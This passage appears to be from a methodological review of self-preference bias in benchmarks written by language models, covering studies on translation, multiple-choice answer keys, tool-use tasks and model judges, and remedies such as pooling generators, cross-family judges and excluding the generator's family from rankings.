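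Other builders have tested more models. *BenchBench* (2026) has a panel of models attempt the items from every generator. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write about 600 code-completion tasks from the same prompts, then tested nine newer models on them. They used a regression to estimate separate effects for the tested model, the generator, and whether the two came from the same family. The family effect was small and not statistically significant, and the model rankings on the three sets of tasks agreed closely (a rank correlation of at least 0.91). One reason may be that the main score depends on running the code, so matching the generator's style does not by itself raise a model's score.

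*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which tests whether models can spot anomalies in text, also reports almost no family advantage. On each family's items, it compares that family's models with all the others. This controls for differences in item difficulty but not in model ability, so a weak family with a real advantage could look neutral. It also reports that none of the four generator families came first on its own items, but if first place were random, that would happen 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

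### Models that rank themselves first

Translation tests give much stronger evidence of an advantage. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked three models to write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where lower is better.

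| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55, an advantage of about half a place. To separate the effects of writing and grading, they ran two more versions of the experiment. In one, the models wrote the texts but an independent translation metric graded the translations. In the other, the models graded translations of texts written by people.

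| What the model did | Gemini's advantage | GPT-4.1's advantage | Claude's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Graded the translations only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Grading gave every model a larger advantage than writing did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, and doing both gave a larger advantage than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both gave a smaller advantage than grading alone, so only Claude's results clearly support the conclusion. The comparison is rough because the grading-only version used different texts.

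The measure also exaggerates the advantage because ranks are relative. If each model ranks 0.20 places higher on its own test, the other two must rank an average of 0.10 places lower on that test. The formula then gives an advantage of 0.30 for each of the three models.

Some of the writing advantage may come from faulty texts. About 22% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts repeat the same words over and over. One text about mobile phones repeats a single Aymara word more than 50 times, and Gemini translated it into a normal English sentence. Gemini was slightly better than its rivals at removing the repetition, which remained in 90% of its translations of its own faulty Aymara texts, compared with 94% for each of the others.

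The models also seem to write easier texts when they have to supply the answer. When Gemini wrote a reference translation along with each Bemba text, the error score for translations of its texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while the scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude fell only slightly. A generator that writes the answer key while planting a defect might similarly avoid problems it could not solve.

The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model had an advantage of more than 0.15, and several had a slight disadvantage. In a separate test with English chatbot prompts, only GPT-4.1 clearly favoured itself, by about 0.2 places. PROBE's files are in English, so the large effects in Bemba and Aymara are weak evidence about PROBE.

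### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied generated multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. They compare a model's score with the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, which adjusts for difficulty. They then do the same for a test written by people:

self-bias = (own score / reference average) on the model's test − (own score / reference average) on the human test.

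Suppose the reference average is 0.60 on both tests. A model that scores 0.60 on the human test and 0.66 on its own test has a self-bias of 0.66/0.60 − 0.60/0.60 = 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some of the models had seen the human-written tests in training, which would raise those models' scores on the human tests and make their self-bias look too small. This cannot explain the averages, because the same seven models served as the reference group, so their ratios on the human test must average exactly 1, whatever they had seen in training.

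Yuan and colleagues measured three possible sources of the bias separately. To isolate the effect of wrong answer keys, for example, they kept the human-written questions but had the tested model write the key.

| Source | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total self-bias, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

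The three sources add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong keys are clearly the largest. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key will often make the same mistake when it takes the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and counts as correct.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models' expected scores are, on average across a group, at least as high when each model is scored against its own key as when it is scored against keys written by the group. Suppose model A chooses the first of two answers 70% of the time and model B chooses it 30% of the time. If A writes the key by answering the question, A will later match it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while B will match it only 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). These rates are the same whichever answer is correct.

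This source of bias should matter less for planted defects, because the generator chooses the problem before writing the file and doesn't have to solve anything. But a related model might rank problems by importance the way the generator does. If a file contains two serious problems, that model would choose the planted one more often than an unrelated model would, without being better at finding problems. PROBE's comparison of generators can't test this because it doesn't include a search for serious problems other than the planted ones.

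### What mixing generators achieves

Yuan and colleagues reduce this bias by using several models to generate the tests. The models pool their lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. An algorithm then combines the tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the combined results. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the method reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

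Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and keys lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting to 0.014. Much of the reduction from combining the tests is dilution, because a model in a pool of five equal generators wrote only a fifth of the items and has an advantage only on those, even if each item is as biased as before. A model from outside the pool wrote none of the items, so it remains at a small disadvantage.

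The keys can still be wrong when self-bias is low. In mathematics, OpenAI's o3-mini judged 87.7% of the keys correct before the remedy and 89.2% after it. Pooling preserves mistakes that the generators share, and the weighting could penalise a generator that got the answer right. Pooling also preserves shared artefacts, like those that let a program trained on one model's sentences predict another's labels.

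A benchmark can favour individual models even when several model families wrote its tasks, as in *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require external tools such as databases and web services. For 17 of the models, the researchers could compare success on tasks written by the model's own family with success on the rest. The average difference was only 0.5 points, but the differences ranged from −19.0 for MiniMax-M3 to +28.2 for GPT-5.4-mini.

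Some of this variation is noise. The published percentages imply that MiniMax's family wrote only about 25 of the tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points. GLM-5.1, which came second overall, solved 71.9% of about 115 tasks by its own family and 46.4% of the others, a gap that is harder to attribute to noise. Those tasks may have been easier for every model. The comparison can't rule this out because, like PROBE's, it doesn't include other models' scores on the same tasks.

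Kamiński and colleagues then recalculated each model's score without the tasks its own family wrote. GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the ranking otherwise hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.997). This correction could be unfair to GLM-5.1, because if its family's tasks are easy, they still raise its rivals' scores but no longer raise its own. Comparing two models only on tasks that neither family wrote would be fairer.

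### Changing the text, the judge or the ranking

Selecting more varied texts reduces the bias only partly. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts out of every 200 that were least similar to the model's other texts. With independent grading, this reduced Gemini's advantage from 0.21 on a random selection to 0.17 and GPT-4.1's from 0.24 to about 0.20, and it eliminated Claude's advantage of 0.05. When the models also did the grading, the selection made no difference to GPT-4.1's advantage. This method requires generating four times as many texts as the test needs.

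Builders can also give the generator less to write. For *SOMA* (2026), a test of understanding body movements in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates. Fixed rules derive the correct and incorrect answers from the video annotations. The builders also remove questions that Gemini and at least one of three other models can answer without the video. These measures leave little room for Gemini's style or for answer keys that repeat its mistakes. An office file needs free prose, so its builder can't restrict the generator as much, but computing the key from structured records, as AutoBuddy-Bench does, protects the key in a similar way.

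If the judge comes from a different model family, the tested model can't favour its own answers when they are graded. Kumarappan and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate code quality because none of the nine models they tested came from Google. Its ratings correlated well with people's (0.81), though they differed widely in 11% of cases. Changing the judge doesn't remove any advantage a model gets from having written the test. In the translation experiment, the models still had advantages of 0.09 to 0.24 places when an independent metric graded the answers.

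Results from a second judge can also be hard to interpret. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, had gpt-oss-120b write fictional advertisements for cryptocurrency investments and then judge whether they followed British rules. Some broke a consumer-protection rule but included reassuring phrases, and gpt-oss-120b judged only 27% of these correctly, although it had written them. A judge from another model family, Kimi K2.6, agreed with gpt-oss-120b hardly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.16).

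Sarkar concludes that the judge is at fault, not the advertisements. But two judges would also disagree if the advertisements were ambiguous, and Sarkar was the only person who labelled them. Independent readers would have to confirm the labels before the disagreement could show which judge was wrong.

The simplest remedy is to leave the generator out of the ranking. Tang and colleagues tested this with RankJudge by using Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5 to generate a second set of 131 conversation pairs. The rankings of the 21 judges on the two sets had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when the two generators were excluded. The order of the other 19 judges therefore depended very little on which model wrote the conversations.

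Excluding only the model that generated a test may not be enough, since related models could share its advantage. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Compared with text from the other family, the models favoured their own text by 0.203 and text from another model in their family by 0.163. The experiment covered only two families and measured reliance on a passage rather than test scores, but it is a reason to exclude the generator's whole family.

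Builders often choose a leading model as the generator, so that exclusion can leave out one of the models readers most want to see compared. The exclusion matters less when the benchmark is for weaker models unrelated to the generator. In the translation experiment, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all produced the same ranking of three open-weight models on translation from Bemba into English.
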